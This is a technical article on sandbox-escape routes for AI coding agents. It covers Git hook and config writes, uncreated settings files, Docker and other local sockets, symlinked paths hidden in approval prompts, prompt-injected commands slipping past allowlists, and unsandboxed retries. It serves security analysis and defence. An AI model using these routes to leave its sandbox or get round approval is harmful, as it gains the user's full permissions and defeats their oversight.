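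Before version 2.5, Cursor did not properly protect Git's settings, including hooks. A malicious agent could write to them, and the next time Git triggered them, it would run the agent's code outside the sandbox without any action by the user (MITRE, 2026). The security company Novee had reported the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Cursor published its advisory for CVE-2026-26268 on 13 February 2026.

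Cohen and colleagues then got past Cursor's path rules by storing Git data in a folder not named .git, which Git allows. The rules covered only particular paths, and this folder wasn't among them. Cursor's Git extension, running outside the sandbox, read the data and started a helper program named in it. Cursor patched this in version 3.0.0. A CVE number was still pending as of July 2026.

Claude Code's list shows how much a vendor has to block to protect Git by path. Anthropic blocks sandboxed commands from writing to the hooks and settings inside .git. It also blocks files that would turn the workspace into a bare repository, which keeps Git's data directly in a folder rather than in a .git folder inside it. On Linux and WSL2, the sandbox deletes certain files or folders that mark a bare repository if they appear at the top of the workspace while a command runs.

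Claude Code makes a further exception for worktrees, which let a developer have several branches of one project open in separate folders. The worktrees share a single .git folder that may be outside the workspace. Claude Code lets commands write to that folder, because committing would otherwise fail, but still blocks writes to its hooks and settings.

Zed chose a blunter rule, which bars its agent's terminal from writing to .git at all. The agent can ask the user for other extra permissions, but not this one, because it could then install hooks that run outside the sandbox. The rule is easy to understand, and because it covers the whole folder, it is less likely to miss a dangerous file there. However, committing also writes to .git, so the agent presumably can't commit its work from the sandboxed terminal. Zed acknowledges that if a project contains a submodule (a Git repository nested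 in another), an agent could still install a hook that runs when the developer commits from an ordinary terminal.

### A settings file that did not exist yet

CVE-2026-25725 in Claude Code shows how a vendor can know which file is dangerous and still fail to protect it. Claude Code reads project settings from two files, one usually shared with the team through Git and the other holding the developer's personal settings for that project. Both can define hooks, which run outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command must not be able to change either file.

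On Linux, bubblewrap protects files in an otherwise writable workspace by placing a read-only view over each one. The view needs an existing file to cover, so a program that builds its list of protected files from those already present leaves missing files unprotected.

According to MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox explicitly protected the personal settings file but left the shared one unprotected if it did not exist when Claude Code started. Its folder was writable, so malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook that would run with the developer's full permissions the next time Claude Code started.

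The shared settings file was often missing, because a project doesn't have one until somebody creates it. The code ran on a restart, which a user might try if a session seemed to be misbehaving. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in the assessment it added to the record.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2 and disclosed it on 6 February 2026. According to its current documentation, while a sandboxed command runs on Linux or WSL2, the sandbox now places an empty, read-only file at each protected path where no file exists. The command can't change or replace these placeholders, and the sandbox removes them when the command ends.

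Seatbelt on macOS does not need them, because its rules can forbid creating a file at a given path as well as changing one.

If a session is killed before it has cleaned up, its empty placeholder files stay in the project, and later sessions make them read-only again at every start. If one of these placeholders occupies the settings file's path, Claude Code can't save the user's choice when they answer an approval prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". The user then gets the same prompt in the next session, even though the sandbox was supposed to reduce repeated prompts.

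Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code's diagnostic command warns about leftover placeholder files and lists them. Earlier versions left them behind without warning. Anthropic tells users to delete them by hand, but only while no other Claude Code session is running in the project, presumably because that session may still need them.

Fixing the flaw is worth this side effect. An unsaved preference is annoying, but the user can correct it by deleting an empty file, whereas the flaw could have given an attacker control of the user's account on the machine.

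### What protected paths stop, and what they break

A protected-path list forbids writes to certain files inside an otherwise writable folder. Claude Code's list covers its own settings, the folders for skills, subagents and custom commands, and the configuration file for MCP servers. It also covers the settings folders of VS Code and JetBrains editors, and shell startup files, which a new shell runs automatically. Some of the protection extends to folders above the workspace, because Claude Code loads configuration from there too.

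Such a list is effective against known dangers because the operating system enforces it, whichever program inside the sandbox attempts the write. Checks on the text of a command are less reliable. OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Directory Change Bypasses Write Protection* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-25722, in which Claude Code failed to check writes to protected folders properly when a command first changed to another directory. Changing directories changes which file a relative path refers to, so a program that inspects the text has to keep track of the current directory, while the kernel works with the file's actual location.

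Lists of protected files also interfere with legitimate work. Many teams share skills and editor settings through Git. If a colleague has changed a skill, Git has to replace a protected file to merge the change, so the merge fails inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic says Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Approving this lets the merge go through, but it gives Git, and any hooks Git runs, the user's full access for that command.

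Users can't exempt an individual path from Claude Code's list, even with a rule that allows writing to the surrounding folder. The only way to lift the protection is to turn off file isolation for every path. This prevents developers from unprotecting a dangerous path just to make one merge work, but it may tempt someone with a stubborn problem to turn off file isolation entirely. The bare-repository protection causes a similar but smaller problem, because it stops sandboxed commands from writing a file called "config" at the top of the workspace, even in a project where that name has nothing to do with Git.

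A list of protected files is hard to keep complete. Any program on the developer's machine may read the project folder, and a vendor cannot know every extension that its users install. An update can also make a harmless file unsafe. Dangerous data can appear under an unexpected name, as in Cursor's Git flaw, and a file that needs protection may not exist yet, as in CVE-2026-25725. The list would also have to include macros and build scripts, which are part of the code that the agent is meant to edit.

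Links between files can make a path lead to one place when a program checks it and to another when a program uses it. In an example from Zed, the user approves write access to a folder at a permission prompt, and another process replaces the folder with a link to somewhere else before the sandbox starts. The gap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker could try repeatedly and would need to succeed only once. Zed's sandbox detects the switch and refuses to run the command. If a link appears where a protected settings file should be, Claude Code's sandbox also protects the file that the link points to, but only from the next command onward.

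Users can undermine even a complete list of protected files by exempting commands from Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an exempt command is a script in the workspace, or a tool that takes its instructions from a file there, Claude can write that file and then have it run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's example is Docker Compose, which starts containers as described in a project file. That file isn't on the protected list, and Claude may need to edit it for ordinary work.

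### What a trust prompt covers

Editors based on VS Code have an older defence, Workspace Trust. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor asks whether they trust it. If they say no, the editor opens the folder in a restricted mode that disables tasks, debugging and many extensions. They can still read the code, which is often all they want to do with a stranger's project.

The trust prompt works best against a repository that is hostile from the start, because a task file that came with the download won't run if the developer declines to trust the folder. But restricted mode also disables many useful editor features, so developers who want to run the tests or use the debugger have a strong incentive to accept.

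The trust prompt is poorly suited to a coding agent because it concerns the folder as it was when the developer opened it. Developers normally trust their own projects, and rightly so. If an agent then reads a hostile bug report and writes a task file, the file appears in a folder already marked as trusted. Cohen and colleagues recommend that products track whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, and ask for approval when an agent creates or changes something that can start a program on the host. An agent seldom needs to change a task file or a hook, so asking about those changes would interrupt the user far less than asking about every command.

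A trust prompt also has to make clear what the user is agreeing to. Claude Code asks "Do you trust the files in this folder?" when it starts in a new directory. According to the GitLab Advisory Database, the original warning did not explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Users could easily have thought they were only allowing it to read the files. Anthropic fixed this by changing the wording, so accepting still gives the same permission.

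Claude Code versions earlier than 1.0.111 could run code from a project before the user had accepted the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536), so changing the dialog's wording would not have helped.

Other tools have had the same problem with timing. In June 2026, the security company Cymulate reported that several AI coding tools on Windows could run a program from the project folder instead of the real Git, because they looked for Git by name and Windows can search the current folder before the folders where trusted programs are installed. According to The Hacker News, GitHub's Copilot CLI did this at startup, before it displayed its trust prompt. Google's Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app were also affected.

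Another company, Mindgard, had reported the same weakness in Cursor on 15 December 2025. When a user opened a cloned repository, Cursor ran a file named git.exe at its top level, and it did so repeatedly while the project stayed open. The attack needed no agent or prompt injection, because the file came with the repository. Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026, after seven months without a fix. Three days later, MITRE's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) listed the flaw as CVE-2026-63093, with a severity score of 8.7.

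Cursor replied in its user forum that such reports were outside its bug bounty programme. Under what it called a shared responsibility model, customers choose which repositories and tools they open. It conceded that it had not replied to Mindgard promptly, and called this a process failure that it was fixing. It recommended Workspace Trust but did not promise to change the behaviour. Whether Workspace Trust helps depends on whether Cursor checks for trust before it looks for Git, which Mindgard had not tested. Mindgard had also not tested any version newer than 3.2.16, so it was unclear whether later releases had the flaw.

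The other vendors were also reluctant to act. By early June, GitHub had paid Cymulate a bounty but lowered the report's severity, and Google had accepted the finding as valid but had not released a patch. OpenAI rejected the report on Codex, reasoning that an attacker who can replace Git already has access to the system. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the attacker only had to publish a repository containing a file with the right name, without replacing the installed copy of Git.

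Cursor's argument is stronger. Developers who build and run a stranger's project are choosing to run its code, and no editor can make that safe. But opening a folder to look at it is a much smaller decision. According to Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, VS Code does not run Git from the workspace in this way, and Cursor introduced the behaviour after basing its editor on VS Code. If so, Cursor could stop it without taking away anything VS Code users rely on.

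In the meantime, Mindgard suggested that administrators use Windows application controls to block programs with such names anywhere under the folders where developers keep projects. The rules should match the file's name and location, because an attacker can easily change its contents. Mindgard advised everyone else to open untrusted repositories in a disposable virtual machine.

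## Local sockets and background services that act for the agent

A daemon carries out requests from other programs with its own permissions, so a sandboxed process that can reach one may be able to use it to do something the sandbox forbids the process from doing directly. The daemon can act at once, whereas a project file affects the host only when some program reads it.

### Who does the work when a process asks a daemon

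In the earlier example, one test failed because it could not reach a database in a container. Suppose the agent tries to start that container itself. The command it runs is a client that sends a request to the container daemon and prints the reply. The client inherits the sandbox's limits from the shell, but the daemon does not, because it was running before the agent started. When the daemon creates files, sets up a network and launches the database, the kernel checks each operation against the daemon's permissions, not the client's.

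A daemon could in principle treat a sandboxed caller differently, but it can't identify one by user account. Although it can look up the account at the other end of a Unix socket through the kernel, the agent's commands run under the developer's account, so a request from the test runner comes from the same account as one the developer typed.

Docker Desktop is one of many such services. Cohen and colleagues also list package managers, build daemons, emulators and local databases. They argue that a sandbox that blocks file writes but leaves a powerful daemon within reach has only moved the boundary to the daemon's interface. The potential harm depends on what the daemon will do for a caller, and ranges from little for a database server that holds test data to a great deal for a container daemon.

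### What the Docker socket gives a caller

Docker's daemon normally runs as root, the account with full control of a Linux system, and takes requests through a Unix socket. A client can ask it to share any folder on the host with a new container, without limiting what the container can do there. Developers need this to give a container their source code, but the shared folder can also be the whole disk. Docker warns in its security documentation that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon".

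Most developers do not want to enter an administrator's password for every Docker command, so they add their account to a group that can use Docker's socket. Docker warns that membership of this group grants root-level privileges. Every program the developer starts, including a coding agent, inherits this membership.

Early versions of the Docker daemon listened on a localhost port, but Docker switched to a Unix socket in version 0.5.2 because web pages could forge requests to the port. Web pages could later connect to Claude Code's editor extension in much the same way. A web page cannot open a Unix socket, and file permissions decide which accounts may use it, but neither restriction stops a command that an agent runs under the developer's account.

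Until July 2026, the wrapper ai-jail made this socket available inside the sandbox by default if Docker was installed. Every version up to 1.15 did this without warning the user. The developer chose this default because agents often need Docker to start a test database, and had noted in the documentation that it favoured usability.

On 25 July, a user called mdindoffer reported that ai-jail's default Docker access gave a sandboxed agent the equivalent of root on the host. ai-jail's developer confirmed the report and released version 1.16.0 the same day. Docker access is now off unless the user requests it, and requesting it triggers a warning at launch. The developer called the old default a design mistake. They had known the danger in the abstract but had not recognised that such a default was itself a vulnerability. Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp had worked correctly, but they limited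 only the agent's processes, not the Docker daemon.

### How a sandbox blocks a socket

On Linux, making the disk read-only does not stop a program from connecting to a socket, because connecting does not count as changing a file. A seccomp filter can stop it, but only by blocking all Unix sockets, including harmless ones. The filter can check what kind of socket a program asks the kernel to create, but when the program then connects that socket, the filter cannot check the address, which for a Unix socket is a file path.

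Claude Code's filter is optional, so users have to check whether they have it. According to Anthropic, the sandbox panel shows when the filter is missing. Even with the setting that stops Claude Code from starting without a working sandbox turned on, users still have to check, because the sandbox works without the filter.

ai-jail instead leaves sockets out of the file system that the agent sees. It replaces the folder where Linux services usually keep their sockets with an empty one, and then adds back only what the user's settings allow. This makes it possible to admit one service and not another. It works less well when the settings add back a whole folder, because every socket in that folder comes with it.

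Seatbelt on macOS treats connecting to a Unix socket as a network operation. Its rules can name a path, so a profile can allow one socket and refuse the rest. Claude Code's profile refuses every connection except the one to its proxy unless the user makes an exception, and this needs no extra component. But a profile that allows all network operations also allows every local socket. A user who turns on network access to download packages may not expect this to let the agent connect to Docker.

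OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a finer control in Codex, a list of Unix sockets that marks each socket's full path "allow" or "deny". The list starts empty, and Codex's network proxy enforces it. A "deny" entry also cancels an "allow" entry inherited from another settings file, so a developer can drop a socket that a shared configuration permits. OpenAI recommends using the list sparingly, for local tools such as Docker. A separate setting, whose name begins with "dangerously", bypasses the list.

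The list protects a user only while the proxy is running, and the proxy is off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out the combinations:

| Command network access | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off (the default) | On or off | Commands have no network access |
| On | Off (the default) | Commands can make any outbound connection directly |
| On | On | Commands can reach only what the domain and socket lists allow |

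The middle row shows the risky configuration, which a user can enable by changing one setting. A user who wants Codex to install a package has to know about a second setting to restrict the connection.

### Three vendors, one report

In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) reported that sandboxed agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could reach Docker Desktop when network access was on. All three had sandbox profiles that deny by default, which avoided the mistake that Pillar Security found in Antigravity. These stricter profiles did not prevent this because they restrict only the requests that the agent's own processes make to the kernel.

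According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), a Cursor agent in sandboxed mode on macOS could read and change the user's home directory and run commands on the host with the user's permissions, without a further approval prompt. This was possible only if both Docker Desktop and a command-line tool for development containers were installed. The vulnerability's severity score is 7.7.

Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three vendors and got three different answers. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and agreed that the Docker socket should not be accessible from inside the sandbox. It published advisory GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc and fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

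OpenAI agreed that Codex was not meant to behave this way and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to request a CVE. Its reasons were that the behaviour depended on the user's configuration and environment, so it did not affect every session, and that the network proxy in the current permissions model denies access to Unix sockets unless the active profile allows them.

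The first reason is accurate, since Codex's network access is off by default. But Lisichkin writes that Cursor's network access also had to be turned on, and Cursor still treated the problem as a serious flaw. The second reason applies fully only when the proxy is running. OpenAI's documentation describes network access without the proxy as unrestricted, and turning on the network does not start the proxy. A user who has turned on both is well protected, but one who has turned on only the network has the setup that Lisichkin tested.

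Google's Gemini CLI team replied that this was not a bug because the documentation already describes the risks. That is fair to users who read the warning and accept the risks, but the connection stays open for everyone else too. A sandbox is most useful to people who do not know which services on their laptop are dangerous.

Some press reports wrongly described the problem as fixed everywhere. Techzine wrote that the vendors had resolved the issue affecting all three tools. The Next Web wrote that three vendors had released patches, although Google had fixed neither this problem nor the two in Antigravity. The error may come from the overview by Cohen and colleagues, which lists all three products in a single row with the status "Issue is fixed" next to Cursor's advisory. Users of Codex or Gemini CLI can't assume that an update has cut the agent off from Docker, and need to check whether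 network access is on and, in Codex, whether the proxy is on too.

### Letting an agent use containers with less risk

Blocking the socket stops the agent from running the tests in many projects, because they keep their database, message queue or whole development environment in containers that the agent can no longer start.

Anthropic describes Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and advises users who need it to exempt a narrow group of commands, such as those of Docker Compose, rather than all Docker commands. Exempted commands run outside the sandbox under the usual permission rules, so the user may see an approval prompt, depending on the mode.

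Exempting commands works best when the agent calls Docker directly. Claude Code matches the text of the command line, so a test script that calls Docker internally stays in the sandbox and fails. The user could exempt the script instead, but that is unsafe if Claude can edit it.

Another option is to put a filter in front of the daemon. The filter accepts requests on its own socket, passes on the harmless ones and rejects the rest. mdindoffer suggested one for ai-jail that would let a container share only folders the agent can already write to. This suits a coding agent well, since a container running a test database seldom needs anything else from the host. ai-jail's developer is considering the filter for a later release. General-purpose filters like this already exist.

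A filter of this kind has to recognize every way of making the same request. Docker Desktop's optional Enhanced Container Isolation feature restricts containers' access to the Docker socket. GCVE's *GHSA-3f9v-226v-2qc9* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how a container could get around this restriction. A request can specify a shared socket in either of two fields, and Docker Desktop checked only one. Using the other field gave a container full access to the daemon, along with the user's login details for any container registries they had signed in to. Docker's own developers wrote this check and knew the interface, so a third-party filter is at least as likely to miss something.

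Another way to limit the damage is to run the daemon without root, so that a program that takes control of it gets only the user's permissions. Docker has a rootless mode, in which the daemon runs under the user's own account, and Podman, an alternative to Docker, works without root by default.

On a shared server, that is a large improvement, because root could read every user's files. It is a smaller improvement on a developer's laptop, where the sandbox exists to protect the user's own access keys and projects. ai-jail's developer points out that an agent with a rootless Podman socket could still overwrite the user's SSH folder, so ai-jail does not expose that socket by default either. Rootless containers also have slower and more limited networking, and some container images are designed to run as root. Podman imitates Docker's socket, but some testing libraries and editor plugins behave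 differently with it.

Since version 1.10, Docker has also been able to map root inside a container to an unprivileged account on the host, though this is off by default. The feature is meant to limit what a program can do if it breaks out of its container, but it doesn't control who can send commands to the Docker daemon, which is the issue with a coding agent.

Running the agent in a container without the Docker socket does not always keep it from controlling the host's Docker daemon. In August 2025, GCVE's *GHSA-4xcq-3fjf-xfqw* (2025) recorded a flaw in Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074, that let containers send privileged requests to the daemon without having been given its socket, even with Enhanced Container Isolation enabled. In some configurations, including Docker Desktop on Windows with WSL, a container could also access the host's drive with the user's permissions. A separate daemon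 inside a small virtual machine keeps the agent's containers away from the host's daemon.

### Other services that vendors warn about

Docker is the best-documented case, but vendors also document other services that can act for a sandboxed process. The table shows what each service does for a caller, how one tool treats it by default, and what stops working without the service.

| Service | What it does for a caller | Default in a named tool | What stops working when it is blocked |
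|---|---|---|---|
| WSL's link to Windows | Starts Windows programs on the host | Claude Code: blocked only if the optional socket filter is installed | Starting Windows programs from Linux commands |
| Apple Events on macOS | Makes other applications open or carry out scripted actions | Claude Code: blocked | Opening files and applications, AppleScript, signing in through a browser |
| systemd's user manager on Linux | Starts background services under the user's account | ai-jail: not offered, though display access may expose it | Tools that run jobs through the user manager |
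| Display server on Linux | Draws windows, passes on input and manages the clipboard | ai-jail: allowed, except in lockdown mode | Graphical programs and clipboard utilities |
| ssh-agent | Uses stored private keys to log in to other machines | ai-jail: blocked | SSH logins that depend on keys held by ssh-agent |
| Servers on localhost | Depends on the server | Claude Code: direct connections blocked | Tests that need a local database or development server |

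On WSL, a developer may want a sandboxed Linux command to open a Windows program, for example to view a report. Because the filter cannot tell sockets apart, the only Claude Code setting that allows this opens every Unix socket to sandboxed commands, including the Docker socket if it is present.

Claude Code has a separate setting for allowing Apple Events, but turning it on considerably weakens the sandbox. macOS asks for the user's consent before one program sends script commands to another that is already running, but not before a sandboxed command uses an Apple Event to launch an application. Claude Code therefore ignores this setting in a project's files, so a repository cannot lift the block for the people who download it.

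A user can instead exempt the macOS command that opens files and applications from the sandbox. Each use then goes through the permission rules, so the user can stop a suspicious one. But Anthropic warns that the command can launch any file or application, including one that Claude has just written.

Most Linux distributions use systemd to start and supervise background services. Each logged-in user has their own systemd manager, which other programs contact over a message channel called the user bus. ai-jail leaves access to this bus off by default, and its documentation calls such access dangerous because an agent could use the manager to start a service outside the sandbox.

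However, ai-jail's default display access weakens that protection, because it exposes a folder of session sockets that includes those of the user bus. When display access is on, enabling user-bus access only adds the settings that help programs find the bus. Anyone who wants to keep an agent away from the user manager should also turn off display access, and most terminal-based work does not need it. ai-jail's web browser profile keeps display access but covers the known user-bus sockets with placeholders that refuse access. Doing the same for coding agents would let people keep the clipboard without exposing the user manager.

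The case for blocking ssh-agent is less clear. This program holds the user's private keys in memory and uses them to prove the user's identity when another program logs in to a server, without revealing the keys to that program. A sandboxed process that can reach ssh-agent can log in as the user for as long as it stays connected to ssh-agent, but it cannot copy the keys.

Blocking access to ssh-agent can lead users to expose their key files instead, which is riskier. Anthropic advises people whose Git connections fail under Linux to check that the key is readable as a file, since the sandbox may block ssh-agent. A coding agent that can read the key file can copy it, although a passphrase may protect the key and the sandbox's network limits make it harder to send anywhere. ai-jail normally hides both the key files and ssh-agent. A single option exposes both, so users can't use it to expose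 only ssh-agent, the safer of the two. ai-jail can also show the coding agent a separate folder of keys in place of the real one, which limits the damage to whatever those keys unlock.

On macOS, Git over SSH does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, even for approved servers, because the connection cannot authenticate to the proxy. Anthropic recommends switching the project to HTTPS. The alternative, exempting Git's network commands from the sandbox, lets them contact any server.

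### Servers that trust anything on the same machine

Some programs accept requests on a localhost port without authenticating the sender. Editor bridges and MCP debugging tools have done so, and many development servers and databases do the same on the assumption that only the developer can reach them.

Claude Code blocks direct connections to these servers on every system it sandboxes, but the ways around the block differ. On Linux, each sandboxed command has a private localhost, so it can connect to a server it starts itself but not to the host's servers. The database test in the earlier example therefore has to run outside the sandbox, with access to all the developer's files, just to open one local connection.

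On macOS, a setting lets sandboxed commands use the host's localhost, which would let the database test work inside the sandbox. But the setting covers every port, so the commands can also reach every other service listening on localhost. Anthropic gives the example of a debugger that requires no authentication and could act for the command outside the sandbox. The setting also lets a sandboxed command run its own server, which may accept connections from other machines.

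The proxy is another way to reach local servers, because it runs on the host and shares the host's localhost. An approved domain name can resolve to any address, including the host's own. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an approved name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to the host or to certain other local addresses, such as the one where cloud servers can request their own credentials. A developer who needs such a name can approve the address with a specific port, which exposes only the service on that port.

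Claude Code's proxy will connect to an approved name on a private network, such as a company's internal package server. Codex's proxy, when it is on, blocks such names until the user changes a setting. Codex also requires an exact entry for localhost, so a rule that approves all websites does not cover it. OpenAI warns that checking which addresses names resolve to reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but does not eliminate it. It advises people who face that threat to also restrict outgoing connections at a lower level, such as with a firewall.

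## What the user approves and what then runs

The person using a coding agent can do anything on the host that their account allows, so they can let the agent affect the host outside the sandbox even when the sandbox works correctly. They might approve an action, let a command run without its usual restrictions, or run the agent's code in an ordinary terminal. In each case, what happens may differ from what the user meant to allow.

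### The path in the prompt and the file on the disk

An approval prompt often names a file or folder, but the path may lead somewhere else by the time the agent program uses it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

In the earlier example from Zed, the user approves access to a folder, and just afterward a symbolic link to another location replaces it. The request looks harmless because the agent can already write to the folder's parent. Zed detects the change and refuses to run the command, but without that check a malicious agent could gain write access to any folder it can read. Claude Code's file tools have a similar safeguard. According to Anthropic, when a tool opens a file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that the permission check approved.

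Such checks don't help if the prompt misled the user from the start. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported such problems in six coding assistants. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a malicious repository containing a symbolic link that looked like an ordinary settings file. When the agent edited it, the change went to the file the link pointed to, which could be outside the workspace and could control who can log in to the machine. Several of the confirmation dialogs showed only the link's name. Other products wrote the file before the user could refuse.

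| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An option to undo, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | The link's name | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | The link's name | Fixed in May 2026, with a CVE under consideration |
| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject, after the write | Acknowledged the report, with no fix by publication |
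| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report, with no fix by publication |
| Claude Code | The link's name | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |

Anthropic argued that the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that a person can't give informed consent to a write if the prompt hides its destination. Wiz has the better argument, because in its test of Claude Code the real target appeared in the model's reasoning but never reached the user. Claude Code's editing tools also run outside the per-command sandbox, so the operating system would not have limited the write once the user approved it.

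The two companies also disagree about when Claude Code began to warn users. Wiz tested version 2.1.42 and found that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and show a warning. Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. If so, the version Wiz tested already had the warning, and Wiz does not resolve this contradiction. The editing tools now refuse to write to a path that is itself a link. If a link elsewhere in the path leads outside the working folders, the prompt shows the real destination.

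The same mistake can occur in a sandbox without any prompt. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* describes how Codex's sandbox followed links out of the workspace, which could let a malicious repository overwrite other files and possibly run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

Prompts for shell commands have a different weakness. They show the command rather than its effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative kind of prompt it examined. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies designs that tie each approval to one exact effect. These designs completed all 97 harmless tasks in a test, averaging 0.75 prompts per task. But simulated approvers answered the prompts, so the test doesn't show whether people would make better decisions.

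### Commands approved in advance

Users can also approve a command permanently. In Claude Code, the answer "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule for later sessions. Some agents also come with a list of commands that their developers consider safe. Both are command allowlists, and both are weak if they match commands only by name, because what a command does also depends on its options and on the settings in force when it runs.

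Codex used to trust "git show", which normally displays a recorded change, and ran it outside the sandbox without asking. But the command can also write its output to a file. Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*, reported that an injected instruction could use this to change the project's Git settings, so that a later Git command ran the attacker's code with the user's permissions. Fogel argues that whether a command is safe depends on how it is invoked.

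OpenAI received the report on 7 January 2026 and fixed the flaw in Codex 0.95.0 on 4 February. According to OpenAI's release notes, Git commands that can write or destroy data no longer bypass approval. Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026) reports that Codex now inspects a command's options and any settings the command overrides. The flaw scored 8.6 and has no CVE number.

The first reviewers of Fogel's report could not reproduce the problem, because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel answered that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would then have stopped the command. This is a good reason to assess the allowlist separately from the model's behaviour.

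Earlier versions of Codex had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025) records that versions before 0.9.0 automatically approved a text-search tool even when the command included options that should have required closer review.

Inspecting a command's options works only if the agent program reads the command the same way the shell does. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* describes a later flaw in which Codex and PowerShell interpreted part of a command differently, so a Git command that wrote to a file could again skip approval. This time the file-system sandbox stayed on, so the write succeeded only where the sandbox allowed it. OpenAI has released an update, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

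A user can read the whole command correctly and still miss something that changes what it does. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* explains that Cursor's allowlist mode let some shell built-ins (commands that are part of the shell itself) run without approval, although they were not on the list. An injected instruction could use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read, and so alter what a trusted command did.

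The user might then see an accurate prompt for an ordinary Git command, approve it, and run the attacker's code. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, notes that this worked even when the allowlist was empty. Cursor received the report in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 2.3 in January 2026. It now requires approval for any command its parser cannot classify, and its documentation describes the allowlist as best-effort. CISA listed no known exploitation in MITRE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-22708*.

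Rules that forbid commands by name have the same limits as rules that allow them. Zed points out that an agent barred from running Git directly could still run it through another program. Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile".

Allowlists are still useful for avoiding unnecessary approval prompts if something else limits the damage when they are wrong. In the first Codex Git flaw, the trusted command ran outside the sandbox, so one wrong allowlist entry was enough for the attack to work. In the later flaw, the attack also required that the file-system limits allow the write.

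Many users write much broader rules than these vendors did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands by June. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. Allowing any Python program to run is close to allowing everything, because a Python program can start other programs.

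### Claude Code's unsandboxed retry

Some tools do not work in a sandbox at all. When a command fails there, Claude can request to run it again without the sandbox. This unsandboxed retry gives the command the user's full access to files and the network. Anthropic describes it as an escape hatch for incompatible tools. In an interactive terminal session, the permission mode determines who decides:

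| Permission mode | Who decides on the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The user, at a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
| Auto | A classifier, which is a separate model that reviews the command |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody. The command runs |
| Don't ask | Nobody. Claude Code refuses the retry |
| Plan | The classifier, the user or nobody, depending on the session's settings |

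Since version 2.1.283, Anthropic has started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode unless another setting applies. So with the default settings, a model usually determines whether a command may leave the sandbox.

An allow rule that matches the command removes even that review, because it also approves the retry outside the sandbox without a prompt. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has allowed the project's test command to avoid repeated questions. When the database test fails, Claude can rerun it with the developer's full access. The developer may not have meant to let the tests run outside the sandbox.

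Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as those that allow every shell command or every Python program, so these commands still go to the classifier. A narrow rule that allows one test command stays in effect.

Users can switch off the retry by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false, which the sandbox panel labels strict sandbox mode. Even then, commands that the user has exempted run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code runs without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, unless the failIfUnavailable setting is also on. Before version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could turn the retry back on after the user had turned it off in their personal settings.

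A less drastic option is a rule that requires a prompt for every retry of a Bash command. The rule takes precedence over allow rules and applies even in auto and bypass modes. It suits a developer who is at the keyboard and occasionally needs an exception, while strict mode makes more sense when nobody is there to answer the prompt.

Codex also separates the sandbox from the choice of who approves exceptions to it. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but the user can assign them to a reviewer model instead. The reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

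### Code that the user runs by hand

Strict mode restricts Claude but not the developer. If a Git merge fails on a protected file and the retry is off, Anthropic advises the user to run the merge in another terminal. For some deletion commands that Claude Code has refused, Anthropic tells users to read the whole command and then run it in their own shell. Users can also type shell commands directly into a Claude Code session, and these usually run outside the sandbox even in strict mode.

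A command that the agent suggests and the user runs by hand skips the sandbox, the approval prompt and the classifier. Anthropic correctly notes that the user has the same access in any other terminal, and a sandbox for an agent would be of little use if it stopped the user from working. But Zed warns that an agent unable to run a script in its own terminal may be able to trick the user into running it elsewhere. This can happen without the user copying a command, because an ordinary build can run a build script that the agent has changed. If the user does copy a command, escape sequences may have altered the text on the screen.

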